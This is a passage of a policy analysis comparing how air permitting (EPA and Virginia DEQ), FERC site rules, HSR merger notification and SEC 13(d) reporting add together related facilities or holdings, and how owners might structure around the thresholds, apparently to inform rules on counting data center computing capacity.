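EPA's definition of a source does not include motive. Whether the two plants are one source depends on whether 1.25 miles is close enough to be adjacent, regardless of whether the owner chose that distance to avoid PSD or for engineering reasons. EPA's Meadowbrook letter warns against artificially separating a source, which suggests that motive matters, but that letter concerns control between companies.

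EPA has written firmer language elsewhere. Under its general rules for hazardous air pollutants, dividing the ownership of an operation within one facility does not change which standards apply unless control really changes. The same rules forbid an owner from splitting a plant's reconstruction into parts to avoid the requirements for new sources. Merger law and securities law also have provisions against avoidance.

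Where motive does matter, it helps to ask whether the owner would have built the same thing without the threshold. BorderPlex's engineering explanation partly answers this. The need to keep the data halls together explains why the power plants were not among them, but it does not by itself explain why the plants had to be so far from each other. Early site plans could show whether one parcel had room for both plants, and whether the company chose two sites before or after it asked the state about aggregation.

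The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* for the redesign's fuel-cell plant gives the same coordinates as the earlier notice for the East plant. This could mean that one site had room for most of the campus's power supply all along. But fuel cells and turbines need different amounts of space, and a single pair of coordinates does not show the site's boundaries.

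The owner's plan for operating the plants would be stronger evidence. If one control room could shift load to the West plant whenever the East plant approached its cap, the two caps would work as a single allowance of 490 tons. If each plant had its own customers and could not replace the other, the plants would be separate in operation as well as in their permits.

Closeness to the threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that Acoma knew about the threshold and wanted permission to emit as much as possible while staying below it, but the company said so openly when it asked for synthetic minor limits. Any owner whose plant could emit 521 tons has a reason to ask for a cap just under 250, even if the plant has no neighbor, because a lower cap would limit how much electricity the plant could generate.

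Officials can infer more from two caps just below the threshold for plants with the same operator and customer. The owner seems to have needed more than one allowance, which gives it a motive to split. The caps do not show that it acted on that motive, since an owner with good reasons for having two separate plants would probably ask for the same caps.

A regulator with data on many sites could also look for clustering just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. If far more facilities report 240 to 250 tons than 250 to 260, the threshold is probably changing what owners build or what limits they accept. Maslyn Locke, a lawyer at the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, told the news outlet Source NM that she had seen other air permit applications right under the limit. But a cluster could consist entirely of single plants with legitimate caps. To find splitting, the regulator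 would have to check how many facilities in the cluster share an owner, a customer or a construction schedule with a nearby facility.

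## Virginia's distance bands for data centers

Whether Project Jupiter's two gas plants were one source depended on whether plants 1.25 miles apart were adjacent, and neither New Mexico nor EPA had set a distance for adjacency. Virginia has published distances for data centers in *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines*, a memo that its Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issued in January 2025 for its own staff and the public.

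The question comes up often in Virginia. Loudoun County, near Washington, has more than 250 data centers, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026), and developers frequently want to build close to existing ones.

### The three bands

Virginia uses the same three conditions as EPA to decide what counts as a single source. The distance bands apply only to the adjacency condition, and only when the facilities have a common owner. DEQ measures the distance between the two property boundaries.

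| Gap between property boundaries | DEQ's general view |
|---|---|
| 0.25 miles (1,320 feet) or more | Not adjacent, so separate sources |
| Between 0.125 and 0.25 miles | Decided case by case |
| Less than 0.125 miles (660 feet) | Adjacent, so one source |

A facility can include several buildings, so the bands apply between campuses, not between data halls on the same campus.

In the middle band, DEQ asks whether the facilities fit EPA's "common sense notion of a plant", but it also reads EPA's 2019 memo as making physical distance the only consideration for adjacency. These two instructions are hard to combine, because an official looking at a gap of 0.2 miles already knows the distance and needs some other fact to decide the case. DEQ did not suggest one, and the 2019 memo excludes signs of a functional relationship, such as a shared substation or a private road between the campuses.

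A developer in the middle band can't get a firm answer on adjacency early. DEQ does not approve projects before it has a complete application, and it warns that no adjacency decision is final until any required public participation is over. *Data Center Air Permitting in Virginia*, by the consultants Sadler and Olt (2026), recommends meeting DEQ before applying. DEQ's first formal response comes up to thirty days after the application, and the developer may have bought the land by then.

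The outer bands are not binding. DEQ says the memo is neither a regulation nor a final agency action and does not change the legal definition of "adjacent". Officials could still find that two campuses 0.26 miles apart are adjacent if the evidence supported it, and an opponent of the permit could urge them to. DEQ wrote the memo for minor source permits and warned that major sources would probably face further requirements.

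Even so, the bands seem to work as a practical rule. Sadler and Olt were still teaching them to clients in May 2026. They said that putting each data center in its own limited liability company does not create separate owners, because DEQ follows ownership "to the top". They also think DEQ is likely to combine a data center with the power plant that serves it, even if different entities own them. That would be stricter than EPA's Meadowbrook test if the owners were independent, but Virginia has discretion to interpret control.

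Virginia DEQ had not revised the bands by September 8, 2026, the date of its list *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). Nearly all the permits on the list are for minor sources. Two are Title V operating permits, and none is a major New Source Review permit.

Many of the permits cover several buildings. In August 2025, for example, Virginia DEQ (2025) gave Amazon one permit for a five-building campus in Manassas. Vantage has separate registrations in Loudoun County for its VA2, VA3 and VA16 data centers and for a group of five others. The list gives no distances or reasons, so it is unclear whether the bands decided any of these cases.

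Vantage's VA2 has a permit to emit up to 95.0 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the major source threshold in Northern Virginia is 100 tons. If DEQ combined VA2 with a neighbor that could emit as little as five tons, the two would be a major source. VA2 actually emitted 44.7 tons in 2025, according to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026), but the threshold applies to potential emissions.

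### Sixty generators and a strip of land

The emission rate table in DEQ's memo lists older diesel generators at 18 pounds of nitrogen oxides "per MW". The table leaves out the unit of time, but it must be an hour, because Sadler and Olt give the standard for these engines as 6 grams per horsepower-hour, or about 18 pounds per megawatt-hour.

Suppose a data center in Northern Virginia has sixty of these generators, each with a capacity of 3 megawatts. At full output they produce 180 megawatts and emit 3,240 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1.6 tons. They emit 100 tons in about 62 hours.

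Sixty-two hours a year is enough for routine use but not for a long power failure. DEQ's sample schedule for testing and maintenance takes 33 hours per generator, which leaves 29 for outages. In June 2025 a substation failed at Microsoft's data center in Leesburg, and the company ran 62 emergency engines over seven days. Virginia fined Microsoft nearly $2.5 million for exceeding its limits on carbon monoxide and other pollutants, CBS News reported. The sixty generators in the example would reach 100 tons on the third day of such an outage if they all ran continuously at full output.

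Suppose the same company owns a second, identical data center nearby. If the two count as separate sources, each can emit just under 100 tons. If they count as one source, their 120 generators can emit just under 100 tons combined, a limit they reach in 31 hours.

| Gap between the properties | Likely result | Hours per generator before reaching 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 miles | One source | About 31 |
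| 0.2 miles | Case by case | About 31 or 62 |
| 0.3 miles | Two sources | About 62 |

At 0.1 miles, the company could not complete DEQ's sample testing schedule at full output without passing the threshold. It would have to test at lower output, install cleaner engines or apply for a major source permit. Sadler and Olt estimate that Virginia takes one to two years to process a major permit, compared with four to six months for a synthetic minor one. A major permit costs $89,041, plus $49,467 for the Title V permit, while a synthetic minor permit costs $4,240. A major permit would also require emission offsets, which are scarce in Northern Virginia.

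The company could change the result at 0.2 miles by selling land. The gap between its properties is 1,056 feet, 264 feet short of the outer band. If the company sells an unrelated buyer a strip 264 feet deep along the side of one property that faces the other, the gap becomes 0.25 miles and the data centers are generally separate sources. The sale would not move the generators or make the air cleaner, and the company might keep an easement across the strip for its cables.

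At 0.1 miles, the company would have to give up 792 feet, perhaps half from each property, and might not have that much spare land. Selling the strip to its own subsidiary should not work, because DEQ treats the parent as the one in control. Selling one entire data center to an independent company would make the distance irrelevant, because the two data centers would no longer be under common control.

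A purchase can have the opposite effect. If the properties are 0.3 miles apart and the company buys a 300-foot strip between them for parking, the gap falls to about 0.24 miles and the case-by-case band applies.

DEQ does not plan to reopen old adjacency decisions just because it has published the bands. But it may have to reevaluate any decision, old or new, if property boundaries or ownership later change. A company that sells a strip of land therefore has grounds to ask for separate treatment, while one that buys land risks losing it. *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, National Law Review, 2025) advises owners to consider whether a property transfer could trigger a reevaluation.

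DEQ did not address sales made only to widen the gap. It could disregard them, since facilities in the outer band are only "generally" separate. That flexibility is one advantage of guidance over a fixed rule, but it also leaves an owner with a good reason to sell unsure of the result.

Measuring between generators, as EPA does with equipment at oil and gas sites, would make this kind of splitting more expensive, because moving a generator costs far more than moving a boundary. But a data center's property lines are on public record before anyone builds, and the distance between them does not change when the owner adds a generator.

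The bands also leave open the daisy chain problem that EPA had to solve for oil wells. If three campuses sit in a row, each 0.3 miles wide and 0.1 miles from the next, the first and third are 0.5 miles apart and would generally be separate sources without the middle campus. DEQ did not explain whether their closeness to the middle campus makes all three a single source.

Cleaner engines have made aggregation less of a burden for new projects. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2026) set stricter emission limits for data center generators in applications filed from July 1, 2026. Developers filed nineteen applications that spring, in time to use the older standards, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* (2026).

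DEQ's table lists the cleaner diesel engines at 1.8 pounds per megawatt-hour, a tenth of the older rate. If officials assume EPA's usual 500 hours a year, one data center with sixty of these generators could emit 81 tons a year, and two could emit 162. If DEQ counted the two together, they would still need a limit on operating hours to stay minor, but that limit could be a little over 300 hours a year per generator, which leaves plenty of time for testing and outages.

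### Campuses built in stages

The bands do not deal with a campus that a developer divides over time, by applying for one phase and later for the next.

Under Virginia's minor source program, if a developer builds a project in phases within five years of each other, DEQ may add their emissions together to decide whether the project needs a permit and which pollution controls it must have. The major source program has no set period, so DEQ can consider whether to count two phases together no matter how long the developer waited between them.

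Amazon's IAD-180 data center in Loudoun County shows that a campus can add buildings in well under five years. In September 2025, Virginia DEQ (2025) issued a permit for generators at that building alone. By March 2026, DEQ's list showed a permit under the same registration number for four buildings, IAD-180 through IAD-183.

Federal law treats phases as one project if they are "substantially related", a phrase EPA adopted in January 2009. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) explains that a company must combine nominally separate changes that depend on each other technically or economically. EPA also presumed that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related, although evidence can overcome the presumption. After years of reconsideration, it decided in November 2018 to keep the policy. According to Gibson Dunn, the relevant factors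 are the timing of the changes, how the company characterizes them for financial purposes, what its representatives say about them, and how far the changes depend on each other.

Suppose a developer in Northern Virginia builds three phases on one site, in 2027, 2030 and 2036, and each can emit 60 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. DEQ may combine the first two for minor source review because they are three years apart, but the third is outside the five-year period.

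The second phase, however, does not trigger major New Source Review unless officials treat the two phases as one project. It brings the site to 120 tons but adds only 60 tons to a source that was still minor. The three-year gap favors the developer because EPA presumes that phases that far apart are separate projects.

DEQ is more cautious than that calculation, advising data centers to avoid exceeding the major source threshold "at any stage of development". A developer who followed this advice would accept limits that kept the whole site below 100 tons from the second phase on. DEQ says it gives this advice because data centers are routinely built in successive phases.

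EPA's test can fit that pattern poorly. A data hall can usually operate without the next one, and the developer may not build the next one until it has a tenant. On that evidence, the phases don't depend on each other, even if the developer planned all of them from the start. Financial records and public statements may weaken that conclusion, because a developer that borrowed money for a four-building campus, or announced one to investors, will find it harder to describe the second building as a new idea.

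### The federal distance rule for small power producers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has used distance bands since the end of 2020 in its binding rules under the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which Congress passed to encourage independent power producers. Utilities must generally buy electricity from plants that qualify, including small plants that run on renewable energy. To qualify, a small plant's capacity, "together with any other facilities located at the same site", may not exceed 80 megawatts. As in air permitting, owners therefore have a reason to split a project, but here they do it to gain a guaranteed customer.

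FERC's first rule, issued in 1980, treated two plants as being at the same site if they were within one mile of each other, used the same energy resource and had the same owner. Plants more than a mile apart were at separate sites. The rule was easy to apply, but a developer could build several 80-megawatt solar farms just over a mile apart and each one would qualify.

FERC revised the rule in 2020. The current bands, in eCFR's *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities*, apply to affiliated plants that use the same energy resource:

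| Distance between plants | Treatment |
|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site, with no exception for contrary evidence |
| More than one mile but less than 10 miles | Presumed separate, but evidence can show otherwise |
| 10 miles or more | Separate sites, whatever the evidence |

Two affiliated solar farms of 60 megawatts each, half a mile apart, count as 120 megawatts and exceed the cap. If they are five miles apart, each qualifies unless someone shows that they are at the same site. In its 2020 order, FERC listed evidence that could help show this, including a shared grid connection, common financing and construction within twelve months of each other. If the farms are eleven miles apart, each qualifies regardless of such evidence.

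FERC measures from the edge of one plant's generating equipment to the nearest edge of the other's, so selling a strip of land would not change the measured distance. It can also waive or modify the method for good cause.

The solar industry and environmental groups challenged the new rule in court. According to the consulting firm Concentric, one of their arguments was that the word "site" has a plain meaning, which FERC's bands contradict. The Ninth Circuit upheld the bands in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). It also found that FERC should have prepared an environmental assessment before changing its rules, but it left the rules in force while FERC corrected the mistake, because striking them down would have been very disruptive.

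The majority relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* the following year. Bracewell's *DC Circuit Charts Path On FERC Orders In Loper Bright Era* (2025) explains that another FERC order may now have to stand without that deference.

The site rule would probably survive a similar challenge, because the statute leaves the meaning of "same site" to be "determined by the Commission". EPA had no such wording in *Summit*. Judge Bumatay, who dissented on the environmental claim, would have upheld the site rule on the statute's text without deference. A legislature that wants an agency to set distances can avoid much of this argument by expressly giving it that power.

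FERC's middle band is also more predictable than Virginia's. An owner with plants five miles apart knows that FERC will treat them as separate unless the evidence shows otherwise, and knows what kind of evidence matters. In Virginia, the owner of two data centers 0.2 miles apart doesn't know how DEQ will treat them by default or what evidence could change that. DEQ could fix this without changing its distances by stating which result it presumes in the middle band and which facts would overcome that presumption.

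## Merger notification and counting by ultimate parent

In merger notification, a company making a large purchase must add up everything its corporate family is buying from the same seller, however many subsidiaries take part and wherever the property is. The counting rules are more exact than those in air permitting, so a company can usually work out from a few percentages and dates whether it has to report a deal.

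### What a buyer must report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 applies to purchases of shares, other ownership interests and assets. If a deal is large enough, both sides must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, generally for 30 days, before closing it (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The agencies use that time to decide whether to ask a court to block the deal. They can also challenge deals that were too small to report or have already closed, but separating two businesses is much harder than stopping them from combining.

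The FTC adjusts the thresholds each year in line with gross national product. For deals closing on or after February 17, 2026, the basic threshold is $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). Deals above $535.5 million are reportable regardless of the companies' size, unless an exemption applies.

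A deal valued between those two figures must be reported only if the companies are also large enough. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains that one side must generally have assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million, and the other at least $26.8 million. Assets and sales are counted across the whole corporate family, so a large company can't pass as a small one by buying through a new subsidiary.

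Litigation has left companies with a choice of two notification forms. The FTC introduced a longer form on February 10, 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had sued the month before, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and had not justified the extra burden (Katten, *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*, 2026). A federal court in Texas struck down the new form on February 12, 2026, and on March 19 the Fifth Circuit refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal. The old form took effect again that day, but the FTC continued to accept the new one from anyone who preferred it (Bromley, English and Todaro, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*, 2026). The lawsuit over the form's contents did not concern the rules that determine which deals require a filing.

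The Act covers acquisitions rather than internal growth. A company that builds its own data center and fills it with new computers usually has nothing to report, however large the building, because the rules exempt new goods bought in the ordinary course of business.

### Finding the ultimate parent

To apply the thresholds, a company first has to identify its ultimate parent entity. *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions* defines this as an entity that no other entity controls. The ultimate parent and everything it controls, directly or through other companies, make up one "person", and the Act's duties apply to persons in this sense.

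A person or entity controls a corporation if it holds at least 50 percent of the voting shares or has a present contractual right to name at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership, limited liability company or other unincorporated entity if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the entity dissolves.

In the regulation's main example, corporation A holds 100 percent of B, 75 percent of C, 50 percent of D and 30 percent of E. A controls B, C and D but not E. If nobody controls A, then A is the ultimate parent, and the person consists of A, B, C and D. If one individual owns most of A, that individual is the ultimate parent, and any other companies he or she controls are part of the same person.

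A business can have two ultimate parents, as R does if P and Q each own half of it. A partnership can also have two if one partner is entitled to half of the profits and another to three-quarters of the assets on dissolution. In merger notification, this only means that more parties may have to file, but a government that added up computing capacity owner by owner would need to avoid counting R's data centers twice in the national total.

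Control is all or nothing, and it passes down the whole chain of ownership. Suppose A is entitled to half the profits of two partnerships, B and C. B and C each take a third of a new partnership, E, and an outsider takes the last third. A will receive only a third of E's profits, but it controls E because the rules treat B and C as part of A and attribute their combined two-thirds to it.

These tests need much less judgment than the power-to-dictate test in EPA's Meadowbrook letter. An official can apply most of them with a list of shareholders and a partnership agreement.

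### What the buyer already has

The next step is to add some of the buyer's earlier purchases to the new one. Under the text in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, all the voting shares in a company that the buyer will hold after the purchase count toward the threshold, however long ago it bought them. A buyer that holds $130 million of a company's shares may therefore have to file before it buys another $5 million. The rules use the market price to value listed shares that the buyer already holds, so a stake that cost $60 million can bring the buyer close to the threshold by rising in value.

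For assets, the rule covers the 180 days before the buyer signs a letter of intent or agreement in principle for the new purchase. The buyer adds to that purchase any assets it acquired from the same seller in that period and still holds. It also adds assets it agreed to buy from the seller in that period if the agreement is still in effect but the purchase has not closed. It leaves out any earlier purchase that was subject to the Act, because the agencies already had a chance to review it.

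### Two purchases from one seller

Suppose a company called Parent owns two subsidiaries, North and South, and each buys a data center from a company called Seller. They buy the buildings and equipment as assets. North pays $80 million and closes on March 2, 2026. South agrees to pay $70 million for the other. Parent and Seller are both large enough to meet the size test, and no exemption applies. Each purchase is below the $133.9 million threshold, but together they come to $150 million.

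If South signs its letter of intent on July 1, 121 days after North's purchase closed, that purchase is inside the look-back period. Parent has to add the two purchases together, even though it used two subsidiaries, because it controls both. Parent and Seller must then file and wait before South's purchase closes.

If South signs on September 15 instead, 197 days have passed. Parent counts only the $70 million, and nobody has to file, even though Parent ends up with the same two data centers from the same seller eleven weeks later.

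Other small changes to the July 1 version also affect the count:

| Change | Does Parent add the $80 million? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, and it must file |
| South signs on September 15 | No, the first purchase is too old |
| North resells its data center in May | No, Parent no longer holds it |
| South buys from an unrelated seller | No, the rule covers only one seller at a time |
| South buys all the shares of the company that owns the second data center | No, the look-back covers only assets followed by assets |
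| North and South each buy all the shares of a company that owns one data center | No, the first company no longer belongs to Seller |

Whether a buyer acquires shares or assets can therefore matter more than when it buys them. In an official example reproduced by CustomsMobile, a buyer acquires assets and then, within 180 days, shares from the same seller, and the two purchases are not added together. According to an FTC overview, a buyer that acquires the shares first must add the two purchases, unless it reported the share purchase or a particular exemption covered that purchase.

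According to the same overview, a buyer never adds in a controlling interest in a company that it acquired earlier from the same seller, however recent that purchase was. North could buy one company on Monday and South another on Tuesday, and the two prices would be added together only if the purchases were really a single transaction. A compute facility rule that copied these provisions would have a serious weakness, because developers often put each data center in its own company and can sell the company instead of the building.

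Counting by seller also fails to capture a buyer that accumulates assets from many sellers. A parent company could spend $1 billion on ten data centers, buying each for $100 million from a different, unrelated owner, without having to file for any of the purchases. That may be tolerable in a rule for judging whether one deal harms competition, but it would not suit a rule meant to identify who has a large amount of computing capacity.

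### Section 801.90 and the purpose of a deal

Fixed percentages and dates are easy to plan around, so the FTC added a general anti-avoidance rule, Section 801.90. It requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", and to apply the Act to the deal's substance.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010) gives the example of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each in a separate corporation. The owner agrees to sell the whole chain for more than the filing threshold, which is $50 million in the example before annual adjustments. Instead of filing, the buyer and seller sign five contracts for $12 million each, which transfer four stores a day for five days. The ordinary rules would not add the sales together because the buyer takes control of each group of stores as it goes. Under § 801.90, the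 five contracts count as one purchase of $60 million.

In a discussion of the clause, FTC staff wrote that the agencies have to show both that the benefit the parties wanted from the deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing, and that the deal was, in substance, one the parties had to report.

A legitimate business reason is not always a defense on the first point. In March 2016 Toshiba agreed to sell a medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. Toshiba needed the proceeds on its books before its financial year ended that month, so there was no time to file and wait. A newly created holding company bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900, and Canon paid about $6 billion for one nonvoting share and a set of options. As structured, neither purchase was reportable. Canon exercised the options that December, after filing and receiving clearance from the agencies.

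The agencies alleged that Canon had really bought the business in March. Canon had paid the full price and would gain or lose if the business changed in value, while the holding company would receive a fixed fee. The FTC staff accepted that Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may have been legitimate, but said the structure helped only because it delayed the filing. There would have been no violation if the parties had chosen the structure for an unrelated tax benefit and the later filing had been a side effect. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in 2019 to settle the case.

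Under the second point, someone who buys shares on the open market and stops below the threshold does not violate 801.90, even if they stopped only to avoid a filing, because the substance of the purchase is the same as its form.

HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) argues that the FTC's question about motive is too simple. In its example, a buyer agrees to buy shares in two closings. The buyer takes an amount below the threshold at once, and takes and pays for the rest only after clearance. This delays the filing, but the buyer gets nothing above the threshold until the agencies have had their review. The objection is fair if motive is the whole test, but it is much weaker once the second question is asked as well.

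HSF Kramer lists warning signs from past cases: a buyer acting as someone else's agent, payment of nearly the whole price before the filing, ownership that moves again after clearance, an early transfer of risk, and a series of steps that would have required a filing if done as a single deal. Officials can check most of these in contracts and bank records without guessing at anyone's intent.

The agencies could also use the clause to treat the two purchases as one if Parent and Seller settled the terms for both data centers in March and put off the second letter of intent until September only to let 180 days pass. The clause would not apply if South first became interested in the second data center in August. EPA's definition of a stationary source has no such clause.

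### Sara Lee's two contracts

In October 1991 the consumer goods company Sara Lee bought the British company Reckitt & Colman's shoe care business in the United States and the United Kingdom. Sara Lee already sold about 90 percent of the shoe polish that American mass retailers carried, and Reckitt & Colman's Griffin brand was one of its few remaining competitors. Sara Lee paid about $25.8 million for the business, which was above the $15 million reporting threshold at the time, but did not file a merger notification.

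Sara Lee had bought the business under two contracts through two subsidiaries. Kiwi Brands paid $13.1 million for the American assets, and Sara Lee UK paid $12.7 million for the British ones. Using two subsidiaries gave Sara Lee no advantage, since it controlled both. But an exemption for certain foreign assets left only the American contract to compare with the threshold.

According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* (1996), the division of the price did not reflect what the assets were worth. Sara Lee's negotiators offered only to buy the whole business, and made each offer conditional on pricing the American part below $15 million. The complaint alleged that they wanted to avoid filing because they feared an antitrust challenge. Their projections valued the American assets at about $17.18 million and the British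 ones at $10.6 million. Dividing the final price in those proportions would have put the American share at about $16 million, still above the threshold.

The government's main claim did not depend on Sara Lee's motive. Under the HSR rules, assets are valued at the greater of their fair market value and the price, and the buyer's board or its delegate must determine fair market value in good faith. The complaint alleged that nobody at Sara Lee had done so and that the true figure was above $15 million, so the company had to file. Only as an alternative did the government argue, under 801.90, that Sara Lee's allocation of the price was a device for avoidance.

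Sara Lee agreed to pay $3.1 million, which the Department of Justice's *Sara Lee Will Pay Record $3.1 Million Civil Penalty* (1996) described as the largest penalty any company had paid for breaking the notification rules. The maximum was $10,000 for each day of violation. The violation lasted about 1,200 days by the complaint's dates, so Sara Lee could have owed roughly $12 million. In a separate case, the FTC had already ordered it to sell the Griffin assets along with another brand, Esquire. The parties consented to the U.S. District Court's *Final Judgment* (1996), so no court decided whether the contracts violated 801.90.

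HSF Kramer also says that parties may price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing. The case shows that, for a purchase of assets, this works only if the fair market value is also below the threshold.

Penalties have risen since. In July 2026, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to settle allegations that they had structured Edwards' acquisition of JC Medical to evade review, according to Honigman's *The FTC’s Largest-Ever Penalty for HSR Act Violations*. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis MedTech $2 million. National Law Review's *FTC Secures Largest Penalty to Date for HSR Violation* (2026) reported that the $12 million total is the largest for an HSR violation so far.

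### Holdings that the rules miss

With a 50 percent threshold, all of a corporation's assets and sales count as Parent's if Parent holds half the votes, but none do if Parent holds 49.9 percent and has no right to name half the board. Parent could hold such stakes in ten corporations without being the ultimate parent of any of them.

Buying 49.9 percent of a corporation's shares may still require a filing, depending on their value. A stake in a partnership or limited liability company is reportable only if it gives the buyer control. A parent company could therefore pay $1 billion for 49.9 percent of a limited liability company that owns a data center without having to notify the agencies.

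A contract can also give a minority owner a great deal of power. One published FTC letter concerns a company with two shareholders and five directors. Each shareholder named two directors, and both shareholders had to agree on the fifth. By the letter's reasoning, neither had control under the contractual test because neither had a right to name half the board, although each could block the other's choice for the deciding seat. Rights to veto a budget or choose the company's operator don't count either, unless they come with half the votes, profits, assets or directors.

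A buyer may be able to get what it wants from a company without owning any of it. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired many of its main employees. HSF Kramer reports that the companies apparently did not file because the FTC does not treat a nonexclusive license as an asset or the hiring of staff as an acquisition. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the deal might violate 801.90. HSF Kramer disagrees, partly because Groq stayed in business and could license the technology to others. This seems right on the facts it gives, because the clause lets officials look at what a company really acquired but does not widen the list of things that count as an acquisition.

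Investment funds can avoid aggregation without any unusual contract. One firm may manage several funds, each a partnership with its own investors. If nobody has a right to half of a fund's profits or assets, that fund is its own ultimate parent, even though the same managers decide what all the funds buy. Three such funds could each buy $100 million of one company's shares. Together they would hold more than twice the threshold, but none would have to file.

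This gap is partly the result of an FTC decision. An older version of the definitions, still on the FTC's website, also treated anyone with a contractual right to name half of the people who ran an unincorporated entity as controlling it. The FTC removed that test in 2005 as part of changes meant to treat different kinds of legal entity as consistently as possible. Since then, control of a partnership has depended on who gets the money rather than who makes the decisions.

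The rules also do not aggregate the holdings of corporations that the same foreign government controls directly. They do not treat a foreign state as an entity, so each corporation is a separate person. This exception could matter more for a register of AI data centers, which may have state-owned investors, than it does in merger law.

Section 801.90 closes some of these gaps when the arrangement is temporary. In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, just below the $15 million threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more Koppers shares, enough to pass the threshold. No partner had a 50 percent interest, and the partnership was too new to have a balance sheet, so it did not meet the size test and did not file. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares under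 options they had negotiated in advance. The agencies called the partnership a device to avoid filing, and Beazer paid $760,000 to settle.

That case depended on the prearranged options. HSF Kramer describes a new company in which two businesses hold 49 percent each and an unrelated third party holds 2 percent. If the new company has no balance sheet and buys something for less than $535.5 million, it too can fail the size test. HSF Kramer argues that 801.90 does not apply if the 2 percent holder will keep its stake, even if the two businesses chose the percentages to avoid filing. If they had agreed to buy that holder out later, the agencies would have grounds to act.

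The HSR rules also count shares held by a buyer's agent as the buyer's own. In three cases in April 1988, the government alleged that investors had used an investment bank as their agent. The bank bought shares in a target company, and either the bank or the investor could later require their transfer to the investor. All three cases settled, one with a $750,000 penalty for Donald Trump. If the bank had been buying for itself, with its own money at risk, the HSR rules would have counted its shares separately from the investor's, even if the two had discussed their plans. Securities law can count such buyers together because they act together, even if neither is the other's agent.

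## Securities reporting and people who act together

Three investment funds with the same manager can each buy a stake in a company without a merger notification, because nobody is entitled to half of any fund's profits. Securities law adds the three stakes together because it counts shares by who can vote or sell them. It can also add together the stakes of investors who have no corporate connection but act together.

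### The duty to report above 5 percent

Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a public company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Congress added the section in 1968, when bidders were increasingly taking over companies by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders, who often had to decide whether to sell without knowing much about the bidder. In *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the Second Circuit quoted an earlier court's statement that the section's purpose is to "alert the marketplace to every large, rapid aggregation or accumulation of securities" that might shift control of a company. The disclosure also alerts the company's managers, who can use the warning to prepare a defense.

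The holder files Schedule 13D, a form that covers who the holder is, where the money came from and what the holder plans to do. In 2023 the SEC shortened the deadline from ten days after crossing 5 percent to five business days, according to The National Law Review. After a material change, the holder has two business days to amend the report. Investors who do not want to influence control can usually file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and many institutions have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file it.

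A holder who goes above 5 percent of a company by accident must still report. SEC (2017) gives an example in a list of staff interpretations that it last updated on November 17, 2026. A customer tells a broker to buy up to 4.9 percent of a company, and the broker mistakenly buys more than 5 percent. The customer refuses to pay for the extra shares and orders the broker to sell them, but still has to file.

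### Whose shares they are

Under the SEC's Rule 13d-3, a beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, whether directly or through a contract, an understanding or some other relationship. This applies even if the share is registered in someone else's name. A person must add up all the shares of a class that he or she beneficially owns, whatever form the ownership takes (eCFR).

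If one manager decides how three funds vote, and each fund has 2 percent of a company, the manager beneficially owns 6 percent and must report, even if the manager owns no part of the funds. Two people can also beneficially own the same share. An investor that hands all voting and selling decisions to an adviser is still a beneficial owner if it can take those powers back within 60 days.

The same 60 days apply to shares that a person has a right to acquire. Suppose a fund holds 4 percent of a company and an option to buy another 2 percent from a shareholder. If the fund can use the option next month, it counts as holding 6 percent and must report. If it has to wait six months, it counts as holding 4 percent for now. This grace period is for passive investors, so a fund that acquires the option in order to influence control must count the shares immediately, even if it can't use the option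 for six months.

A right to acquire shares does not count while it depends on something outside the investor's control, such as a registration statement taking effect. An investor can also accept a term that stops it from converting its preferred shares if the conversion would take it over 5 percent. SEC staff accept such a cap only if it is binding in practice, for instance because nobody can waive it and it also applies to affiliates and later buyers. The cap works much like an enforceable limit on a synthetic minor source.

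Rule 13d-3(b) treats a person as a beneficial owner if they use a trust, proxy, contract or other device to avoid that status "as part of a plan or scheme to evade" the reporting duty. It is arguable whether the rule covers an investor who chooses a lawful arrangement mainly because it does not require a report.

### Three funds with 2 percent each

Section 13(d) also covers two or more persons who act as a "group" in acquiring, holding or disposing of a company's shares. The law treats the group as one person and adds up its members' shares. The SEC's rule extends this to people who act together in voting.

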